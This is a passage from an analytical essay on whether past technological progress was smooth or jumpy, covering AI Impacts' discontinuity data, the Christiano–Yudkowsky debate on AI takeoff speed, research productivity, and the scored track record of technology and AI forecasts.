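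### Jumps by kind of metric

AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each one tracks what people wanted from a technology, though it didn't measure effort. Features, such as the size of a ship, had more discontinuities than measures of performance at the main task. The product features described earlier stand out even among discontinuities equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate.

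| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Discontinuities of a century or more per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2 |
| All others | 22 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

This is roughly what the effort argument predicts. Shipowners want profits, and few try to build the largest ship they can, so somebody willing to lose money can beat the size record by a wide margin. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could only hit targets as large as a city. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, and AI Impacts suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody had a reason to build one.

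Other explanations also fit the table. Product features are probably the best recorded, which makes their jumps easier to find. Repeated jumps in the same series also account for much of the high averages. Metrics for products had about four times as many discontinuities per trend as technical metrics, such as the highest temperature at which a material superconducts, but were less than twice as likely to have any. Features are not always neglected, either, since skyscraper developers have competed openly for height. AI Impacts left open whether trends have fewer jumps when people put more effort directly into them.

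Chess and Go make a closer comparison, because programmers put far more work into chess. AI Impacts found progress in computer chess so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. In Go, Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By 2017 a successor to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a top professional, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano thought some of the gain came from faster hardware and inflated ratings, and settled on a lead of about ten years.

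The neglected game had the larger jump, as we would expect if lower investment makes progress more uneven. But this is only one pair of games, and a large, well-funded team at DeepMind had also taken over from the lone programmers of earlier years.

### Effort in Sempere's twelve cases

Shah also asked whether each of the 12 technologies that Sempere had credited with big jumps was a good precedent for AI.

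| Shah's assessment | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardly anybody was trying to improve the metric | Printing, cars, petroleum, aviation, PCR (a way of copying DNA) |
| A new physical capability, after a huge effort | Nuclear weapons, spaceflight |
| Faster progress because of more effort | Radar |
| Rapid or ordinary progress without a clear jump | Radio, transistors |
| Probably or possibly a good precedent | Aluminium, rockets |

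Shah doubts that anybody had put much work into producing cars quickly before Henry Ford, because cars had only just become commercially viable. For petroleum, the jump was in how much people used. Shah expects such jumps whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and would rather know whether people suddenly became able to heat their homes or travel much more cheaply.

The table supports the effort argument less well than it looks, because Shah admits to knowing very little about most of these technologies. Shah also judged how much effort each had received after learning that it had jumped, which could have biased Shah toward finding neglect. A fair test would have to include neglected technologies that didn't jump. Sempere's list has several likely examples, such as portable gas stoves and roller coasters, which can't have employed many researchers. Neglect may make a jump more likely,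 but it doesn't guarantee one. To find out how much it matters, someone would have to estimate the effort behind all fifty technologies without knowing which had jumped.

### Large efforts that produced large jumps

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a leap that followed an enormous effort. AI Impacts compares explosives by the amount of TNT needed to do the same job. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of percentage growth, that gain would have taken about 5,600 years.

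The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. More spending on ordinary explosives could not have achieved the same result, because chemical reactions release far less energy than splitting atomic nuclei. Researchers can only use up the easy improvements in methods they know about, and physicists had discovered nuclear fission just a few years earlier. By the time anybody understood that a bomb was possible, it was worth a huge effort to build one. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, so its makers couldn't start with a tiny one and scale it up.

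Shah accepts that nuclear weapons and spaceflight involved both great effort and great jumps, but thinks that people who knew the physics could have seen both coming. Shah sees nothing comparable for AI, but concedes that this may be hindsight. The size of the nuclear jump depends on the metric. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destruction, although its estimates are very uncertain. But the leap in power for a given weight mattered a great deal in war, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

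Travel across the Atlantic is a better test, because shipping companies had competed over speed for about eighty years and had a title, the Blue Riband, for the fastest liner. Liners improved gradually, as the effort argument predicts. Then in 1919 two pilots flew across in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had also improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft couldn't compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, and by then they were far faster than ships.

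The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern in the 1950s. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. It cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Four of the ten events that produced robust jumps of a century or more involved crossing the Atlantic, counting the two telegraph cables. Heavy effort made ships improve smoothly, but a different technology could still overtake them. AI Impacts points out that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. A forecaster should therefore also look for rival methods that are improving quickly but can't yet do the job.

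### More money or better technology

A sudden rise in spending can cause a leap even if each dollar buys the same amount of progress as before. At that rate, if a government spends as much in one year as a field normally spends in fifty, the field makes fifty years of progress in one and ends up 49 years ahead of the trend. Anyone who knew about the budget could have predicted this leap, whereas a leap from a new physical principle could surprise everybody.

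Readers of Sempere's survey argued about this distinction in the case of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Sempere thought it might have been a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), ten times as many as the previous largest model, which Microsoft had announced four months earlier. A critic replied that language models' text prediction had improved in a regular pattern as the models grew, and that GPT-3 continued it. In the critic's view, any jump was in how much OpenAI had been willing to spend. Another reader objected that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still be a leap in reasoning or writing code, which might matter more, though this reader didn't think GPT-3 was such a leap.

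Even in size, GPT-3 was only seven or eight months ahead of the trend. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in the previous year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, and at that rate another tenfold increase would have taken about a year.

The critic also considered a hypothetical secret US Manhattan Project for AI, which might have cost $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But AI projects had been growing so fast that the jump equaled slightly less than four years of growth, so it wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

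Even a 10,000-fold leap can count as minor when it is measured in years of normal progress, because the same leap equals fewer years the faster the metric normally grows. A tenfold leap is worth 231 years of progress if the metric grows by 1% a year, but less than seven if it grows by 40% a year. Heavy investment usually speeds up progress, so well-funded fields will tend to have fewer discontinuities by this measure even if their leaps are just as large. This may account for some of the smoothness that people attribute to effort. For a government dealing with the consequences of a new technology, a tenfold improvement overnight could be just as disruptive whether the metric normally grows quickly or slowly.

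Another reader recalled that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts identified had resulted from sudden increases in spending, and therefore expected fewer jumps in AI, where such an increase seemed unlikely. That is reasonable as long as outsiders can see how much AI companies are spending and on what. If a company works on something for a year before announcing it, its staff may see steady progress while everyone else sees a sudden jump.

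### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether the effort argument applies to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until a very powerful AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy over several years first.

Christiano said that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. He separately predicted that people would spend enormous sums on AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world. He guessed that in 2021 they were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and that the total would eventually reach trillions. Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, which supports that part of his argument. But fast growth in spending can also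 produce a jump in progress, and Christiano's view is about fields where many people are already working hard.

In a later exchange with Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano reduced his view to two claims, which he described as typically, though not always, true. First, if many people are working on something and making slow, steady progress, he would be surprised by a giant jump, and he expects such jumps to account for less than half of all progress. Second, if something is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it.

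Yudkowsky accepted that important advances often take a lot of work. He doubted that money can buy unlimited amounts of the right kind of work, because core research teams often don't work well with more than about 50 people. He also recalled that small software companies often beat Microsoft in the 1980s and 1990s, which he thought should not have happened if Christiano's view were right.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that smooth progress in a technology doesn't imply smooth progress in its effects. He gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones but grows if each produces 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons have become fewer than one in the first case and about 22 million in the second, although the two reactors are almost identical. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when it becomes good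 enough at improving itself. Christiano replied that AI would first make research somewhat faster, perhaps doubling its speed, and only later make it dramatically faster. He expects AI to take over most of the research when it is about as fast as human researchers, so progress at that point will not be much faster than before.

They also drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery as humans but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered with a version of the effort argument. He said that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science or build an economy, and that traits can change very quickly when nothing is selecting for them directly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky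 replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, human evolution shows that a small design change can produce a very large gain in ability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also tested their views on EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. By one estimate, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as much practice to play as well. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero. Christiano guessed that the field had made a fourfold gain and then a twofold gain in the two previous years, so he didn't find another fourfold gain shocking. He also thought few people had been working on learning from so little practice.

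Yudkowsky replied that the decisive advance in AI might come from a similarly neglected line of research. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expects powerful AI to emerge from mainstream research, with far more people working on it than worked on even the language models of 2021. He said that a major application of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded area would count against his view.

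This disagreement is hard to settle from history, because almost any jump can look as if it came from a small field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but more were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. If we choose a field's boundaries after seeing where the jump occurred, no jump could refute the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. Christiano's answer was to ask in advance how many people are working on a problem and how much money is at stake, and he repeatedly offered to bet on the results. In the discussion with Ngo and others, he predicted that machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew. That prediction can be tested if people agree on the metrics beforehand.

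The evidence supports a moderate version of the effort argument. Computer chess and ocean liners improved steadily under sustained effort, and many of the most striking jumps were in things that few people were trying to maximise. But effort on existing methods does little to prevent jumps caused by a new principle or by a rival technology crossing a threshold. Christiano himself doesn't treat the argument as decisive. In a comment on the debate, he gave about a 30% chance that the world economy will double within one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of a future like the one Yudkowsky imagines.

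### Progress per researcher

Higher investment can also make fast progress look less remarkable. If AI improves several times as fast as earlier technologies but has many more people working on it, its speed may be unprecedented even if each researcher achieves no more than past researchers did.

Economists measure this with research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the product of two quantities:

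growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip of a given size. Keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a fall of about 94%. The paper reports rising effort and falling productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it covers.

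Steady exponential growth can conceal a huge increase in effort. According to Bloom and colleagues, growth continues because this increase makes up for falling research productivity. This affects how forecasters should use a baseline, because the past rate of improvement in chips partly reflects how quickly companies hired more researchers. If they had stopped hiring, progress would probably have slowed without any change in the technology. Faster hiring might have sped it up, and somebody looking only at the chips could have mistaken this for a breakthrough.

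Adjusting for effort requires an assumption about how much additional researchers speed up progress. That assumption would affect, for example, a comparison between an old technology that improved by 10% a year with 100 researchers and a new one that improves by 50% a year with 1,000.

| Effect of ten times as many researchers | Expected rate for the new technology | Actual rate compared with expected |
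|---|---|---|
| Ten times the growth rate | 100% a year | Half as fast |
| √10 times the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work | 32% a year | 1.6 times as fast |
| No effect | 10% a year | 5 times as fast |

So the new technology's progress could be disappointing or impressive for the effort it received, depending on how much work the researchers duplicate. Dividing progress by the number of researchers assumes that they duplicate none, as in the top row.

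The result also depends on whether we measure progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on an early version of the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the economists' measure, but asks why that measure should be the benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years for 44 years, the amount added per two-year period grows about four-million-fold over that time. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds about 230,000 times as many components as a researcher did at the start, even though productivity falls steeply when measured as percentage growth per researcher. Percentages are the natural choice for a forecaster whose baseline is exponential, but one who expects steady absolute gains would reach a very different conclusion.

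Some of the evidence for whole economies has a different weakness. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies object to measuring innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital can't explain. Total factor productivity can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas, such as factories standing idle in a recession. The objection doesn't affect the result for computer chips, which relies on a direct measure of what the researchers were trying to improve.

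### Gaps in the record of effort

Records of past effort are usually worse than records of past progress. Anyone can measure the Eiffel Tower, but nobody knows how many hours engineers spent thinking about tall structures in the century before it was built. Governments began to collect systematic statistics on research only around the middle of the twentieth century. For earlier periods, historians know most about the inventors who succeeded. Somebody who spent ten years failing to build a better cotton gin contributed to the total effort but probably left no record.

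If early effort is missing from the record, early inventors will look more productive than they were, and modern researchers will look less productive by comparison. The missing effort can also make the argument that low investment caused uneven progress look stronger than it is. If hundreds of forgotten mechanics were trying to improve the cotton gin before 1788, a lack of effort can't explain the apparent jumps in that series.

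Missing records are unlikely to change the conclusion that research productivity fell for computer chips. The fall would disappear only if the figures for the early 1970s left out 17 of every 18 researchers. If they left out half, the number of researchers needed would still have risen ninefold. No similar check is possible for printing or cotton gins, because nobody has even a rough count of the people who were trying to improve them.

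Modern effort is hard to measure too, particularly in AI, where companies spend heavily on computers as well as people. If spending rises tenfold, the number of researchers doubles, and progress becomes three times as fast, then progress per dollar falls by 70% while progress per researcher rises by 50%. Counting researchers will become even less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

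## Whether past thinking about technology was less careful

Even a complete count of past researchers would not show how well they thought. Some people doubt that we can learn much from the past because they believe earlier generations were too careless about technology. This objection combines two claims. The first is that earlier forecasters reasoned poorly, so their mistakes are a bad guide to today's more careful forecasts. The second is that earlier inventors understood their own technologies poorly, so breakthroughs surprised them in ways that modern engineers would avoid. The two claims need separate evidence, because someone can understand a machine very well and still be bad at predicting when it will work.

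### The argument from failed predictions

Several leading researchers in the 1950s and 1960s wrongly predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades. Many people conclude that we should discount similar predictions today. Critics reply that the old predictions were few and vague, seldom came with probabilities, and were made with little effort.

The argument also has a statistical weakness, because until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its arrival date can be proved wrong but not right. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred forecasters each predicted a decade, with ten choosing each decade from the 1970s to the 2060s. By 2010, forty would have been proved wrong and none proved right. The record would be the same whether AI was going to arrive in 2030, in 2060 or never, so it can't help anyone choose between those possibilities.

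Failed predictions matter more if they show that forecasters ignore the evidence. People who always expect AI in twenty years would say so whether or not it was near, so we learn nothing from their prediction. That leaves our earlier beliefs unchanged and gives us no reason to think AI is further away.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this habit in a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. In 34 of them, just over a third, the forecaster expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years.

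Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', which became a popular reason for ignoring experts. That finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

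| Who made the prediction | Share expecting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AI with general abilities | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. The tendency to predict dates about twenty years away remains after the correction, though it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on general AI or to write about the future. They may have known more than others, or chosen that work because they already expected AI soon.

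### Early AI forecasts in context

For *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that some early optimism was real. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would transform science within 16 years, by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, so his expected wait had grown to 24 years.

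Other famous examples are weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

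A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. A majority expected it by 2022, which was too early, but nearly three-quarters rejected the short timetables that people now quote as typical of the period.

Published predictions can easily give the opposite impression, because people who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to publish a date. In a group of 100 researchers with the views in that survey, 27 would be optimists. If nine of them published a prediction but only three of the other 73 did, three quarters of the published predictions would be optimistic. Muehlhauser also checked who had made the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. About 70% came from the earliest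 AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Some careful thinkers had doubts about AI at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed, in which no single component had a simple job. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers' methods, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right. Muehlhauser guesses that an outsider who had spent 15 hours talking mainly to optimists might have believed them, while one who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field would probably have sided with Shannon. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knew what happened later.

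The period had both careless and careful forecasters, and later generations mainly remember the careless ones. This weakens the argument from failed predictions, because the failures don't represent everyone who thought about AI. It equally weakens the reply that people in the past didn't think carefully.

### What counts as a correct forecast

Measuring how accurate past forecasters were requires scoring a large set of their forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from attempts to do this for forecasts of ten years or more, and found little of value. One obstacle is vague wording. For example, a 1964 forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. By contrast,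 anyone can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, discusses an attempt to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about the future but were famous for their stories, not for being right. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and had people mark each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky kept those that looked at least 30 years ahead.

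The percentages he reports leave out the ambiguous predictions. The last two columns below show the percentages if those predictions all count as wrong or all count as right.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Ambiguous as wrong | Ambiguous as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
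| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's score can therefore vary by 21 percentage points even if everyone agrees about the clear cases. The difficulty of the predictions matters too. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Among predictions the scorers rated far from conventional wisdom, he got 10 of 21 right, Clarke got 14 of 24, and Heinlein got only one of 17. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov and unimpressed by Heinlein, and concluded that the group was mediocre overall but not hopeless.

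Scorers can disagree much more widely than this. Admirers of Kurzweil have credited him with 86% accuracy, but the blogger Dan Luu rescored the predictions cited for that claim and found 7%. Karnofsky mentions an assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which found about as many true or nearly true as false or nearly false. Figures like these cannot show whether forecasting has improved, because changing the scorer makes more difference than any plausible change in skill.

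Rules about timing have a similar effect. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) evaluated forecasts from many sources. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives their number as 300. The 2013 paper counted a forecast as successful if the event missed its predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

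The result looks much better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten US Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by 2020. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and fully tested a working system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

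A 1996 forecast that some weapon would exist in 2020 could succeed under one rule and fail under the other. The rule that Fye and colleagues used requires the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027, while the other rule accepts any date up to 2020. If the weapon appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail under the first rule and succeed under the second. If it appeared in 2024, the results would be reversed. Some of the gap between 14% and 76% may therefore come from the scoring.

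Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and turned cautious ones, which said something was possible if research went well, into flat assertions. They show that the accuracy score depends on the measure, since the same 81 forecasts score 81% if those at least half true count as correct, and 89% if a forecast only had to identify a promising area of research.

Forecasts that nobody can check add more uncertainty. In a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Mullins found 761 long-term forecasts clear enough to assess but could establish what had happened for only 435. If half of those 435 had come true, the share for all 761 could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 326 came true.

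Hit rates also leave out the technologies that forecasters failed to imagine, so a forecaster could get every prediction right and still miss a major invention. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the subjective scoring. Shannon made the same point in 1963, observing that people tend to predict faster trains and overlook the possibility of aeroplanes.

### Whether more care has meant more accuracy

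The available scores don't suggest that past forecasters failed mainly because they put in too little work. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, was one of the most respected works of professional forecasting. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of the book's 100 expected innovations to be good and timely forecasts. Karnofsky puts the figure at about 45%, almost the same as for the casual remarks of Asimov and Clarke. Kahn and Wiener may have set themselves harder questions, which would make the comparison unfair, but it provides little evidence that professional effort makes a large difference.

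Kahn and Wiener's bigger mistake was overconfidence. They called their innovations "very likely", which Muehlhauser took to mean a probability of 90% to 95%. The Brier score shows how much that costs. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If 45 of 100 forecasts come true, the scores are:

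at 90% for every forecast: 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

at 45% for every forecast: 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.25

Saying 50% every time would also score 0.25. The overconfident forecaster does much worse than somebody who claims to know nothing, even though the list of predictions is the same. Karnofsky argues that we should separate overconfidence from an inability to say anything interesting about the future. He thinks past forecasters were often overconfident, but that a hit rate of 40% to 50% on interesting questions is still useful. Many forecasters now state probabilities and practise matching them to results, which could greatly reduce overconfidence without giving anybody more foresight.

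Some kinds of care seem to make forecasts more accurate. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. On average, the predictions were only slightly more accurate than random guesses, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Experts who used many sources and admitted uncertainty did better than those who applied one favourite idea to everything. Luu similarly found that all the people assessed from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists had poor records, and that many relied on a few big ideas and a shallow knowledge of each subject. More accurate forecasters knew their field deeply and learned from their mistakes, but Luu had to pick these forecasters from memory, which could have biased the comparison.

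Accuracy also varied by subject. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about gathering and processing information an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about computing did better than average in both the Kahn and Wiener set and the set that Fye and colleagues scored. One suggested explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to extend. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts at predicting whether it would.

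Forecasts of human-level AI lack most of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, but somebody who predicts AI in thirty years gets hardly any feedback. They also distinguish progress that needs only a lot of work from progress that needs a new insight. We can often estimate how long routine work will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. One of their examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, because they doubt that anyone can say when it will be proved.

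Karnofsky thinks forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust than those of the science fiction writers. The AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and the forecasters have generally trained themselves to use probabilities. These differences may make the forecasts more reliable, but Karnofsky presents this as a guess. Luu, however, accuses some of today's long-range forecasters of the same habit as Kurzweil, who rounded figures up until they fitted a theory of accelerating growth.

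Recent AI forecasts offer a partial test. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) describes 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto also mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In 2022 and 2023, however, language models progressed faster than most experts expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

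A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates predicted for particular AI abilities with what happened. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than predicted, and give good answers to questions without a definite answer in 2022, four years early. But when the table appeared, no machine could fold laundry as well as the best humans, which had been predicted for about 2021. The errors went in both directions, so moving every date forward or back would not have corrected them.

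There seems to be no large scored set of AI forecasts made since 2022, so it is too early to say whether the extra care of recent years has made forecasts more accurate. The surprises of 2022 and 2023 show that sceptics have made wrong predictions too. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits he once thought early believers in AI were making a bad bet with their careers. Their success is an anecdote, like the failures of the 1960s, and people who bet on technologies that came to nothing attract less attention. But anyone who treats failed predictions of upheaval as evidence against new ones should also count failed predictions that little would change.

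### Experts who disagreed until the breakthrough

Inventors can misunderstand a technology even if they never make a public forecast. Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that in nearly every major advance he examined closely, the relevant experts disagreed about what would work until somebody succeeded.

The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables. Korzekwa blames this disagreement for the cable's failure after three weeks. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for infections on the body's surface. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection anyway, but doubts and misunderstandings had already delayed the drug by about ten years.

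Such disagreements also arose on projects with large budgets. Manhattan Project scientists' estimates of the first nuclear weapon's power varied widely, and some expected it not to work. In the race to build a laser, few researchers thought Theodore Maiman's winning design, a simple device, was viable. His rivals pursued designs that had clearer practical uses but were harder to make work.

The cable is the best candidate for carelessness, because the team laid it across an ocean while still disagreeing about something it needed to know. The best evidence that disagreement is normal comes from the Manhattan Project, which employed many of the leading physicists of the time and had every reason to get the answer right, but nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion. Korzekwa similarly reasons that experiments settle scientific arguments, so we should expect a good deal of argument before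 the first successful experiment.

Korzekwa also distinguishes uncertainty from a lack of understanding. Researchers argued about whether penicillin was stable and how well it would treat patients, but they agreed that the mould produced a substance that killed bacteria or stopped them growing. In his view, such groups "mostly knew what they didn't know". He admits that he can't define the distinction precisely. It would also be easy to misapply in hindsight, since we now know which of their questions were important.

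Confusion among inventors doesn't necessarily make progress more abrupt. The discontinuity formula subtracts the years that pass before an advance, so a delay of ten years makes the same advance look ten years less sudden. If Fleming's colleagues had understood penicillin at once, it would have been further ahead of the trend in treating infections. Confusion can make progress more abrupt if people overlook many small improvements and somebody later makes them all at once. So a forecaster who believes past inventors were careless can't conclude from this alone that the historical record contains too many sudden advances.

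Four cases also can't show that disagreement is a special sign of an approaching breakthrough. If experts in 80% of research fields are divided at any given time, the chance of finding them divided in all four cases would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, even if disagreement had nothing to do with breakthroughs. Testing the connection would require examining ideas that failed and technologies that improved gradually. Korzekwa mentions one milestone that doesn't fit well, the first flight across the Atlantic, where the competing teams seem to have had nothing major to disagree about.

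Korzekwa describes four patterns in technological progress, including that first versions are usually poor and then improve quickly. He acknowledges that he aimed to present the patterns and did not test them rigorously. Most of his examples began as suggestions for the AI Impacts study of discontinuities, which favoured advances with clear measurements. He gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four is mostly wrong. If the patterns were equally reliable and could fail independently, each would have about an 84% chance of holding up, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

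His cases run from the 1850s to 1960, and the experts don't seem to have become less divided over that time. If AI follows the same pattern, he expects researchers to keep arguing about whether important new abilities are feasible, and which methods could produce them, until somebody demonstrates the abilities. Experts have disagreed about AI so far, and in the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, they often named dates for human-level AI that were fifty years apart.

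## Three current claims that AI is moving at unprecedented speed

Three popular claims about the present speed of AI rely on existing counts and measurements, whereas forecasts about AI can take decades to check. The first claim is that AI is solving famous mathematical problems at an unprecedented rate. The second is that the best models are improving faster than they used to, and the third is that the public is adopting AI faster than it adopted earlier technologies.

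The claim about mathematics holds despite any plausible fault in the records. The claim about adoption holds for comparisons with personal computers and the internet, but not for all technologies. The claim about the models themselves is the weakest. Their progress has probably sped up, but the measurements go back only to about 2022, which is too short a record to show that the pace is unprecedented.

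### Solved problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 now have solutions. Thirty-two of those solutions came in the six months before December 2026. No earlier year had more than four, and 1992 to 2025 had fewer than 32 in total. The most famous of the 32 is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found in November 2026 using internal Claude models. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

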